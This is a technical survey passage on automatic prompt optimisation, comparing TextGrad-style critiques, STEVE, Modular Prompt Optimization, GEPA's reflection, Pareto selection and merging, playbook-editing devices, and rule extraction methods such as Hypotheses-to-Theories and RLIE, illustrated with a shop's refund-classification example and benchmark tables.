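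Melcer and colleagues went through their 30 training questions ten times and, unexpectedly, found no sign of overfitting. A neural network that sees the same 30 examples many times starts to memorise them, so its training score keeps rising while its test score stalls or falls. The prompts also did not learn the wrong answers when the training answers were consistently wrong.

They also asked the optimiser to improve the prompt without showing it any data, and this alone gave significant gains on GPQA Diamond and Multistep Arithmetic. The three-call chain did better than this on Multistep Arithmetic. Without validation, it also did better on Web of Lies and, judging by the p-values in their appendix, on GPQA Diamond. Looking at errors therefore helped, even though it hardly seemed to matter whether the labels were correct.

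### Why false feedback can help

Melcer and colleagues think the optimised prompts mostly convey the task's format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping the answer short enough to finish, or not giving up. The prompts rarely include a lesson from a single question, so a wrong answer to one question does little damage.

One of their best prompts for Web of Lies, for example, had eight sections. They tested it with each section removed and then with each section alone, and only the third made a clear difference. That section told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles are always designed to have definite answers.

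That claim is false, and Melcer and colleagues traced where it came from. In this run, a second model critiqued the answers without seeing the correct ones. The task model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. The critic's feedback was that all three were telling the truth, although the status of one was impossible to determine. The next call generalised this to a claim that such puzzles have definite answers, and later rewrites strengthened it. The false claim raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct and the model used it too often. Melcer and colleagues use the term "prevalence hacking" for gaining accuracy by never predicting the rare class.

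When the optimiser saw the correct answers, it had to allow for cases where "unknown" was right, so its prompts gave milder advice, such as to try several approaches first. This advice described the task more accurately, but the task model often followed it incompletely, gave up early and scored lower.

In a second case study, Melcer and colleagues examined why validation helped a lot in some of the Web of Lies runs with a critic. It could help by rejecting bad rewrites or by giving the optimiser several chances to write a good one. They ran 40 new trials without validation and 15 for each number of candidates from one to five. With one candidate per round, validation could only reject bad rewrites, and it brought no significant improvement (p = 0.44). With five candidates, the improvement was clear (p = 0.0014). In this setting, most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra attempts.

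### What defenders can reply

The tests found no significant loss, but they could have missed a real one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a large effect, equal to 0.8 standard deviations, each comparison of wrong and correct answers had a power of 0.79 in the runs without validation and 0.12 in the runs with it. The comparisons with validation would miss even an effect this large about seven times out of eight. Validation used many more tokens, and the published experiments already cost about $42,500 at list prices. The result is much better supported for chains of critiques without validation than for methods like ProTeGi, which test their candidates before keeping them.

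The choice of tasks also matters, because a strong model can often solve a science question or a logic puzzle by itself, and so may write sensible advice even when the label is wrong. The shop's refund rule, however, is a convention, which a model can learn only from the labels or from someone who knows it. If the employee had labelled the messages at random, no critique could have recovered the rule. Wrong labels should do much more harm on tasks like this, but Melcer and colleagues did not test one.

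The experiments also optimised the prompt of a task model that answers in a single call. TextGrad's backward chain is most useful when a system has several prompts and it's unclear which one caused an error. The experiments show that the chain is often unnecessary for one prompt, but they don't test how well it traces errors to the right prompt among several.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, but they also call automatic differentiation a strong analogy that supports techniques such as batching and momentum. A developer who relies on this analogy may expect longer training to help, or may spend money on correcting labels when a better starting prompt would help more.

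Melcer and colleagues did not find overfitting, but Zhao and colleagues describe TextGrad as highly prone to it after several rounds, because the prompt starts to deal with individual cases. The disagreement may be due to the use of different models. Melcer and colleagues note that OPRO kept improving for many rounds with older models. They add that those models may have needed many small changes, while newer ones write a fairly complex prompt at the first step.

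A critique can also produce a real gradient. *Text2Grad* describes a form of reinforcement learning that matches each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns in the model's output, converts the matches into numerical rewards and uses these to change the model's weights.

### STEVE: checking what each rewrite breaks

Later methods keep the critiques but add more controls. *TextualVerifier* (2025) checks the critiques by having a model break the reasoning into steps, write alternatives and take a majority vote. This raised TextGrad's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, and the checking required an average of 5.9 model calls.

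*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls which examples produce critiques and which rewrites are kept. In numerical training with a squared error, an exactly correct prediction has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change the weights. A language model that has to criticise a correct answer will still write something. In one example, an update based on a correct answer cut accuracy from 74.1% to 38.5%, while an update based on a wrong answer raised it to 88.9%. STEVE therefore writes critiques only from errors.

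That example seems extreme. When Xu and colleagues ran their whole method on correct answers only, accuracy stayed close to its starting level, at 76.5% compared with 76.3% on GSM8K, 86.8% compared with 88.7% on StrategyQA, and 76.1% compared with 77.9% on counting objects. ProTeGi was already drawing its critiques from errors alone in 2023, although Xu and colleagues present this as something earlier methods lacked.

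Learning only from errors brings a problem of its own. With no check on the rewrites, the prompt in their example grew to more than 1,000 tokens, full of procedures for difficult cases, and accuracy fell from 88.9% to 73.2% by the twelfth step. STEVE's second control is a test on examples that the original prompt got right. A new prompt replaces the old one only if

I > λR,

where I is the improvement on the current errors and R is the loss on a sample of 20 of those easier examples. The penalty λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 with each step, so later rewrites have to meet a stricter standard. If several candidates pass, the one with the highest I − λR wins.

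The shop's rewrite fixed three of the four errors, so I = 0.75, and broke one of the six correct answers, so R ≈ 0.17. STEVE would accept it, because 0.75 is greater than λR = 1.5 × R ≈ 0.25. STEVE would reject a rewrite that fixed one error and broke two correct answers, because I would be 0.25 and λR would be 0.5.

The main experiments covered ten benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 as the task model and three newer models as optimisers. STEVE scored more than 15 points above the starting prompt on average and 3.5 points above REVOLVE, a method that also considers how the model's responses have changed over time. Because GPT-3.5 is an old model, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four tasks with GPT-5.4 mini as the task model and GPT-5.4 as the optimiser.

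| Accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Geometric Shapes (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 24.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 27.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

STEVE came first on every task, but some margins are tiny. Its lead on GSM8K-Platinum is about one problem out of 1,009. All the scores on the first two tasks are even numbers, as they would be if each test had 50 problems. If so, the lead on Object Counting is four problems, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points.

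The separate effect of the acceptance test is also uncertain. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on StrategyQA and 3.5 on counting objects. Each test set had 100 problems, so the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. On the counting task, accuracy with the easier sample was 92.0% with 5 examples, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40, which also suggests a fair amount of noise. The extra testing uses the most compute, and one run on this task took 2,298 calls to the task model.

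### Modular Prompt Optimization: one section at a time

A critique of one instruction can lead the optimiser to rewrite others that worked well. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) limits this by dividing every prompt into five fixed sections for the model's role, the context, the task, the constraints and the output format. A critic proposes additions to one section at a time. Another model call then removes repetition from that section, and the method reassembles the sections in the same order. For the shop, the refund rule would go into the task section and could not change the format instructions.

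Sharma and Henley tested the method on two small models, with about 1,200 questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and 1,400 from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). The untuned prompt had the same five sections.

| Accuracy (%) | Untuned prompt | TextGrad | Modular Prompt Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
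| MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B | 57.2 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 53.8 | 53.7 | 55.5 |

The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so TextGrad was no better than the untuned prompt on any of the four tests. The modular method gained 1.7 to 4.3 points. Neither comparison shows how much of that gain came from keeping the sections separate, because the method also gives its critic different input from TextGrad's.

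In Sharma and Henley's formula, the critic receives the section under revision and the rest of the prompt, but no outputs, errors or correct answers. If it sees nothing else, the method is close to one that Melcer and colleagues tested, asking a model to improve a prompt without any data, and its critiques are gradients in name only. Such an optimiser could make the shop's prompt clearer and better organised, but it could not discover the refund rule.

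## How does an optimiser learn from full records of what went wrong?

An optimiser model can infer the shop's refund rule only if its input includes the task model's labels for the messages and the ones the employee chose instead. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives it the whole trace of each rollout, the score and any text the scoring program produced. Agrawal and colleagues released the method in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Like ProTeGi, GEPA uses a model to diagnose errors and rewrite the prompt, and like EvoPrompt, it keeps a population of prompts. It differs from both in how it chooses which prompt to rewrite next.

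### The feedback function

In place of the metric μ, GEPA uses a feedback function, μ_f, which returns a text as well as a score:

μ_f(output, correct answer) = (score, feedback text).

The text mostly contains information the metric already computes. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, it lists the relevant articles the system still hasn't found after each search. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact rules about its output, it lists the rules the answer followed and the ones it broke. For the shop, it could be "Answer given: fault. Correct answer: refund." People can also write explanations for individual examples in advance. The employee might add "the customer wants money back, not a repair", so the optimiser would read the reason for the label as well as the label.

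### The loop, line by line

GEPA uses two separate sets of examples. The feedback set supplies examples for reflection, and the selection set is the validation set on which GEPA compares candidates. On HotpotQA these held 150 and 300 questions, with another 300 for the final test. A candidate is a complete system with one prompt for each module, meaning each step that calls the model. The pool of candidates starts with the original system, which GEPA scores on every selection example. It then repeats six steps:

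1. Choose a parent from the pool by Pareto selection.
2. Choose one module of the parent. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on three examples from the feedback set and record the traces, scores and feedback texts.
4. Reflect. The optimiser model reads the module's current prompt with these records, works out which instructions led to the results, and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the new version, the child, on the same three examples. If its average score is no higher than the parent's, GEPA discards it.
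6. Add a successful child to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The reflection request in step 4 asks the optimiser to infer a detailed description of the task and to include every niche fact it finds, because the task model may not have access to those facts later. It also asks for any strategy that would work on other examples.

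Suppose the shop's batch contains the leaking kettle, the customer who wants a repair "or I'll want my money back", and a question about delivery. The parent mislabels only the kettle message. The optimiser reads all three, so it has an example of a message that mentions money but belongs under "fault". It might write "Answer refund if the customer asks for money back now, and fault if they want a repair first." The child labels all three correctly and goes on to full scoring. Without the repair message in the batch, the optimiser could easily have written the broader rule that mislabels it.

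The test on three examples takes little compute but is unreliable. If parent and child both had a true accuracy of 60% and their results were independent, the child would beat the parent 34% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because both are tested on the same examples, but some useless rewrites will pass and must be filtered out by full scoring.

Full scoring uses most of the rollout budget. On HotpotQA, an attempt takes six rollouts and full scoring takes another 300, so GEPA could fully score at most 21 new candidates with its total of 6,871 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA reached its best results with only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback set, and they suggest using smaller selection sets to save more rollouts.

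*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) develops this idea by expanding several parents and batches at once and fully scoring fewer candidates, 20 instead of GEPA's 30. One of its variants scored highest on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although several variants have more chances to win than one GEPA run. The paper also points out that GEPA has nothing to correct when the parent prompt gets all three examples in a batch right. That would happen in about 22% of batches at 60% accuracy and 73% at 90%, so progress slows as the prompt gets better.

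### Pareto selection

The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four of the shop's messages:

| Prompt | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
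| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Best score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

GEPA looks for every prompt that reaches the best score on at least one message. All three do, but A dominates C, because it matches C on messages 1, 3 and 4 and beats it on message 2. GEPA therefore drops C as a possible parent, though *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that dropped candidates stay in the pool. Each remaining prompt k then becomes the parent with probability

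P(k) = f(k) / Σ f(j),

where f(k) is the number of messages on which k has the best score, counting ties, and the sum runs over the remaining prompts. A leads on messages 1, 2 and 4, and B leads on messages 3 and 4. GEPA therefore picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Both get credit for message 4, which neither solves, so examples that defeat every prompt make the odds more even. Without message 4, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3.

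A greedy search always extends the prompt with the best average, so it would choose A every time and never build on whatever in B solves message 3.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, greedy selection found one improvement and then used up its budget on failed attempts to improve it further. They compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise next on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. On average, Pareto selection gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, greedy selection gained 6.1, and beam search with four prompts gained 5.1. On IFBench, greedy selection ended at 30.4%, below the starting prompt's 36.9%.

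Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more evidence against greedy selection in *Beneath the Surface*, a study of methods that revise an agent's prompts, tools and code while the weights stay fixed. They took four pools of existing agents and used the same process to generate new versions from different members. The highest-scoring agent did not give the largest average improvement in any of the pools. Four pools are a small sample, and the result supports sometimes selecting weaker candidates but doesn't show that GEPA's probabilities are right.

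Pareto selection doesn't protect everything the search finds. GEPA returns only one candidate at the end, so B's success on message 3 is lost unless a descendant combines it with A's. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen evolved agents, four of them from GEPA, with the original agents they evolved from. Over eight attempts at each task, each evolved agent solved some tasks that its original never had and failed some that its original had solved.

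### Merging two lineages

An optional step, merge, combines candidates that have improved in different places. Suppose one line of descent in the shop's pipeline has a better summariser prompt ("keep any request for money") and another has a better classifier prompt. GEPA can build a system with both, without a model writing any new text. It looks for two candidates with a common ancestor, neither descended from the other, whose average scores are at least as high as the ancestor's. For each module, it takes the prompt that has changed since the ancestor. If both lines changed the same module, it takes the version from the candidate with the higher average.

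Merging raised GEPA's average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 points on Qwen3 8B, mostly because the IFBench score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same merge timing for both models.

To test that explanation, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, varied when merging could start and how it resolved conflicts. They tried nine settings on five benchmarks with the same two models. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, at least one setting beat GEPA without merging. But if merging made no difference and all the runs were equally noisy, the best of nine settings would still beat the single run without merging nine times out of ten. When the researchers repeated the Qwen runs with new random seeds, the winning setting also changed on several tasks.

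Reflection produced most of the improvement in these experiments. On Qwen3 8B, the average rewrite raised the validation score about ten times as much as the average merge, and on GPT-4.1 Mini, the average merge lowered it slightly. Zhao and colleagues also tried to use 16 features of the prompts, such as shared wording and a model's rating of their clarity, to predict which merges would pass GEPA's test. The predictions were barely better than chance, so it seems necessary to run the merged system to find out whether it passes.

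### What a learned prompt looks like

GEPA wrote the page-long prompt described earlier for the second search in its HotpotQA system. The original read "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." After optimisation with GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt had several parts:

| Part | Instruction, in short |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find articles that the first search missed and that the answer needs. |
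| Lessons | The first articles often cover one entity. The missing ones often concern a connected or broader entity that the summary mentions. |
| Examples | If the summary is about a song and the question asks for the album, search for the album. |
| Method | Find the entity that the summary hints at, name it in the query, and keep the relevant context from the question. |
| Output | Write one clear question or phrase. Do not repeat the original question. |

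These lessons match the feedback, which listed the articles still missing after each search. The prompt describes how this system fails, which a model could hardly have inferred from the original one-line instruction. MIPROv2's prompt for the same step is more general. It contains an expert role, an instruction to think step by step about how the summary relates to the question, and worked examples.

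The prompts for PUPA, another test task, show how the text grows. The system must rewrite a user's request so that an outside model can help without receiving private details. The starting prompt was two short sentences and scored 82.3. The first successful revision added instructions to generalise names, dates and places, and scored 91.0. Two later revisions scored 94.4 and 94.7. By then the advice was quite specific, such as writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a course code. The first revision produced most of the gain, and the later ones lengthened the prompt further but improved the score less.

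### GEPA against other prompt optimisers

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimisers on GPT-4.1 Mini. The tasks were HotpotQA, IFBench, PUPA, HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Score | Starting prompt | Trace | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
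| IFBench | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 74.2 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average gain | | +3.3 | +5.6 | +6.1 | +12.2 |

GEPA came first on every task, and its runs for the table cost $86 in total. HotpotQA accounted for 5.2 of the 12.2 points. AIME-2025 has only 30 questions, so GEPA's ten-point gain there means three more correct answers on average.

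Agrawal and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, but gave all methods similar rollout budgets. They also gave Trace and TextGrad the same metric and feedback functions as GEPA, though neither supports separate feedback for each module.

Chance also affects the scores. When Zhao and colleagues repeated GEPA without merging on GPT-4.1 Mini, its HotpotQA score had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across three seeds. The lead on any one task could be partly luck, but a lead of six points across six tasks is much harder to explain by luck. Their GEPA scores averaged 58.2 on HotpotQA, 49.6 on IFBench and 46.2 on HoVer, which were lower than the original scores on all three shared benchmarks. They used the same starting prompts and budgets, but differences in how the systems searched for articles may explain some of the gap.

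GEPA has done less well on agents that work through long tasks. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) ran it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. In three of four comparisons, the optimised prompt scored lower than the starting one, by as much as 9.1 points. But GEPA raised scores by 6.4 and 8.0 points on web research and by 3.3 and 9.3 points on ranking answers. The researchers used GEPA's lightest setting as a baseline for their own method, so this wasn't a test of GEPA at its best.

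Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 Mini, for banking support and command-line tasks. GEPA changed the average success rate by between −1.8 and +2.7 points. AHE, a method that can revise more parts of the agent, raised it by 2.1 to 5.9 points. One possible reason is that capable agents fail in ways that a better prompt alone can't fix.

### How much of the record should the optimiser read?

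*Meta-Harness* (2026) tested an optimiser that rewrites the code around a model, and found that on text classification, full traces helped it much more than shorter summaries did. The median accuracy of its candidates was 34.6% when it saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries written by a model, and 50.0% when it had access to the full traces.

*MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar result. Its best candidate reached 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with summaries and 57.0% with full traces. The paper suggests that a summary can hide which call in a pipeline caused the failure, so the optimiser makes a broad change instead of repairing that call. Both experiments concern code on one kind of task, and the advantage of full traces may be smaller for a short prompt like the shop's.

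A full trace helps only if the optimiser interprets it correctly. *BenchTrace* (2026) examined whether agents that reflect on a failure avoid it later. Agents that noticed the failure, found the faulty step and correctly diagnosed its cause avoided it significantly more often than the rest. Finding the faulty step alone was associated with less avoidance, perhaps because the agent then changed the right step in the wrong way. These are correlations, and agents that diagnose well may just be better at the task.

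Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, studied which rollouts to show the optimiser. They ran a search similar to GEPA's on five datasets, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as both task model and optimiser. In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training examples using the parent prompt. The optimiser then usually wrote five new prompts, each based on a group of three of those examples. The best new prompt was fully scored if it beat the parent prompt on the group it was based on.

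The table lists six of the nine strategies compared, with their gains in test accuracy. One strategy shows the optimiser no examples but still uses some to test its prompts. Another also shows it no examples, and sends one prompt per round straight to full scoring.

| What the optimiser sees | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | +33.7 | +1.5 | +8.0 |
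| Errors and successes, balanced | +28.2 | +2.3 | +7.5 |
| No examples and a random mix, in turn | +12.6 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
| No examples, five prompts tested | +12.2 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Random mix | +13.3 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| No examples, one untested prompt | +6.8 | 0.0 | +1.4 |

Showing the optimiser only errors gave the largest average gain because of LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, an optimiser that saw no examples did slightly better if it wrote several prompts and tested them. Melcer and colleagues likewise found that much of the benefit of validation came from having several attempts per round. When a model chose between the five new prompts by reading them, the average gain was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 when the search tested all five.

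Each search ran only once per dataset. The differences on four of the five datasets are at most 3.3 points, which could easily be chance given the variation that Zhao and colleagues measured. The gain on the fifth, LiveBench-Math, is too large to attribute to chance so easily, but it is only one dataset.

The scores used for selection were also sometimes misleading. On the science questions of GPQA, the chosen prompts gained 4.9 points on the selection set, averaged over the nine strategies, but lost 1.7 on the test set. On IFBench, a gain of 10.7 points on the selection set shrank to 2.9 on the test set.

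### Batching, replay and momentum

Numerical training has standard remedies for noisy updates and forgotten lessons. Vassilyev and colleagues tested whether similar devices help when the optimiser edits a playbook. Their starting point was a version of ACE, in which a model reflects on one failed trace per round and then adds, changes or deletes rules. They tried six devices:

- Batching uses three failures for each update, so that one odd case has less influence.
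- Grouped rollouts run the same task several times and show the optimiser a success next to a failure.
- Credit assignment adds an extra run in which the agent notes which rules it consulted and where it lacked guidance.
- A fixed form for reflection (the "auxiliary losses") requires the optimiser to classify each failure, give its root cause and say what the playbook lacks. One of the classes is chance variation, which discourages needless edits.
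- Failure replay keeps earlier failures and returns to them until the agent passes them repeatedly.
- A change log (the "optimiser state") records what changed, why, and which explanations remain open. It imitates momentum by making the optimiser less likely to undo a useful edit when the evidence for it is no longer in view.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the edits for two smaller agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Both agents were tested on two AppWorld test sets, the web-research benchmark BrowseComp+ and the answer-ranking benchmark RewardBench2, which gave eight comparisons. ACE alone improved on the starting playbook by an average of 4.6 points. The table shows the further effect of each device.

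| Added to ACE | Average change (points) | Comparisons improved, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form for reflection | +3.5 | 7 |
| Grouped rollouts | +3.3 | 7 |
| Change log | +2.7 | 5 |
| Batching | +0.9 | 6 |
| Failure replay | +0.8 | 6 |
| Credit assignment | −0.7 | 3 |
| All six together | +3.2 | 7 |

The fixed form and the change log need no extra runs of the agent, so Vassilyev and colleagues concluded that the quality of the diagnosis matters more than the number of rollouts. More than half of the total gain from grouped rollouts, which do need extra runs, came from one comparison, in which Nano's accuracy at ranking answers rose from 62.7% to 77.8%.

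The six devices together did no better than the form alone, but removing one from the full set could still change a score sharply. Without failure replay, Nano's score on BrowseComp+ fell from 51.3% to 33.3%. Without the fixed form, its score on RewardBench2 rose from 69.8% to 82.4%, even though adding only the form had helped there. BrowseComp+ had 150 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Some of these reversals may be noise, but the 18-point drop is unlikely to be.

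Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 AppWorld tasks through the training of the Flash Lite agent and found that it often failed tasks it had solved earlier. In every run, the agent solved each task with at least one version of the playbook, but no single version solved them all. The best version, from the run with batching, solved 93.0%. With the change log, the agent had solved every task at least once by round 10, compared with round 21 for batching. It also later recovered 92% of the successes it lost in the change log run.

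The devices helped most when the playbook started out poor. On the harder AppWorld test set, starting from an empty playbook, Flash Lite ended at 72.4% with all six devices and 44.2% with ACE alone. When it started from a high-quality playbook of nine rules, the difference was only 0.9 points.

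## How are explicit rules extracted from examples, preferences and experience?

With a rule set, people can measure what each statement contributes by deleting it and scoring the rest. The playbooks in Vassilyev and colleagues' experiments were rule sets, whereas GEPA writes one continuous text for each module. If R is the whole set, the effect of a single rule r is

effect(r) = score(R) − score(R without r).

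Suppose the shop has 20 rules and 100 labelled messages. Measuring the effect of every rule takes 21 passes over the messages, or 2,100 rollouts. Overlapping rules can make the measurements misleading. If the refund rule appears twice in different words, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but deleting both would bring back the three refund errors.

Melcer and colleagues ran a similar test on the eight sections of a finished prompt. Many of the methods below test rules during learning and drop the ones that fail. They extract the rules from labelled examples, preferences between answers, or an agent's experience.

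### Coverage and confidence

Rule mining, an older field that searches databases for regularities, evaluates rules by their coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of examples to which a rule applies, and confidence is the share of those examples on which it gives the right answer.

Take the rule "If the customer mentions getting money back, answer refund." It applies to five of the shop's ten messages. Three are the messages that report a fault and ask for money back, and one is a plain refund request that the original prompt already got right. The fifth comes from the customer who wants a repair "or I'll want my money back", which belongs under "fault". The rule is right on four of the five, so

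coverage = 5/10 = 0.5 and confidence = 4/5 = 0.8.

A narrower rule, "If the customer asks for money back now, answer refund", applies to four messages and is right on all of them, so its coverage is 0.4 and its confidence is 1.0. Narrowing a rule often raises confidence and lowers coverage. In the extreme case, a rule about one particular kettle is always right but almost never useful, because so few messages match it.

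Both numbers are rough when there are few examples. A rule with 50% accuracy would still get at least four of five messages right about 19% of the time.

### Hypotheses-to-Theories: a library of rules

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, built a library of reasoning rules with a two-stage method called Hypotheses-to-Theories. In the first stage, a model answers training questions step by step and states each rule as it uses it, such as "a father's sister is an aunt". A program tracks how often each rule appears (coverage) and how often the final answer is then correct (confidence). Rules that meet a minimum for both enter the library. In the second stage, the library is included in the prompt, and the model looks rules up instead of recalling them.

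The two measures differ slightly from the ones above. Coverage here is a count, so the shop's rule would have a coverage of 5. Confidence is the accuracy of the final answer, which also depends on the other rules in the chain. If a correct rule always appears with two others that are each independently right 60% of the time, its confidence would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This may be why Zhu and colleagues tried minimum confidences as low as 0.1. A wrong rule can also be kept if a second mistake cancels the first.

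Tests of the method used CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships, and addition in bases 9, 11 and 16. In a manual review of errors from ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong rules accounted for 65% of the errors on CLUTRR and 81% in base 16. GPT-4 was 99.1% accurate at addition in base 10, so its difficulty in the other bases was with unfamiliar facts, such as 9 + 8 = 11 in base 16.

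| Average accuracy (%) | Step-by-step prompt | With its own rules | With GPT-4's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships, GPT-4 | 50.6 | 64.3 | |
| Family relationships, GPT-3.5 | 21.2 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| Addition, GPT-4 | 57.4 | 78.4 | |
| Addition, GPT-3.5 | 20.8 | 24.1 | 23.7 |

The gains carried over to questions harder than those in training. The family rules came from chains of two or three relationships, but the test chains had up to ten. The addition rules came from two-digit sums, and the test included four-digit sums. GPT-3.5 also improved more with GPT-4's family rules than with its own, so a stronger model can write rules for a weaker one. With this kind of prompt, the same approach barely improved GPT-3.5's addition.

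Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for a large gain. A moderately small number of rules, up to 500 in their experiments, must cover most of the task. The model must also already solve a reasonable share of the training questions, at least 20% in their experiments, or it will rarely produce correct rules. Even GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long unordered list, so they sorted the rules into labelled groups.

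*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) instead arranges rules as a decision tree of prompts. For the shop, the first prompt might ask whether the customer mentions money back. If so, a second prompt asks whether the customer wants a repair first, and the answer decides between "fault" and "refund". Each label comes with the path that led to it, so an employee can find which question was answered wrongly. But in any such tree, a mistake at the first question permanently sends the message down the wrong branch.

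### RLIE: weighing the rules with statistics

*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies all the rules to every example and combines the results with a statistical model. It handles tasks with two possible answers. A language model proposes rules from a few training examples. For each rule and example, it then returns +1 if the rule predicts "yes", −1 if it predicts "no" and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. RLIE drops any rule whose coverage, the share of examples it applies to, is below 0.2.

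Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns a weight β for each rule and a constant b:

P(yes) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

and each z is one rule's result. Suppose the shop only wants to separate refunds from everything else. Let b be −0.3, let the money-back rule have a weight of 1.5, and let a rule that predicts "no" when the customer wants a repair have a weight of 2.0. For the leaking kettle, only the first rule applies, and the probability of "refund" is σ(−0.3 + 1.5) ≈ 0.77. For the customer who wants a repair first, both apply, and the probability is σ(−0.3 + 1.5 − 2.0) ≈ 0.31. The second rule works as an exception to the first, although neither mentions the other.

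RLIE's regression penalises large weights and can push a useless rule's weight to zero. RLIE then gives the language model the current rules and the 20 examples with the largest errors, and the model writes five more rules. The set holds at most ten rules, so RLIE drops the least accurate ones. It repeats the process until the validation score stops rising.

Once the rules are finished, either the regression or the language model can make the final prediction, with the language model receiving the rules in its prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-4o mini on six tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks. In some runs, they also gave the language model the regression's weights, or both its weights and its prediction.

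| Accuracy (%) | No rules | Regression decides | Model decides with rules | With rules and weights | With rules, weights and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55.1 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Dreaddit | 62.0 | 69.1 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| Headlines | 63.2 | 65.6 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 65.3 |
| Paper citations | 56.3 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Machine-written text | 56.1 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 56.7 |
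| Retweets | 65.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| Average | 59.7 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |

The rules did better when the regression applied them directly. This approach came first on five of the six tasks, and the gap on the sixth, paper citations, was negligible. The citation scores are consistent with a test set of only 32 papers and, if so, the gap is one paper over three runs. Some of the other margins are also tiny, such as 69.1 against 69.0 on Dreaddit.

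With the rules in its prompt, the model scored on average only 1.6 points higher than with no rules, and on three tasks it did worse. On the retweet task, it did worst when it was also given the regression's prediction, which it could have copied. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at writing rules and judging them one at a time, but unreliable at weighing many together. This weakness is a problem for the usual practice of pasting a list of lessons into a prompt. But the experiment used a small model from 2024, and stronger models may combine rules better.

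### iPOE: guidelines from explanations

An explanation can show why a label is right. *iPOE* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2026) starts from labelled texts with explanations of the labels. In one example, a writer labelled a text about doing the dishes as "boredom" and explained, "I hate the repetitive nature of dishes. Ugh." A language model turned this into a guideline to choose "boredom" when the text shows a negative reaction to a repetitive or tedious task.

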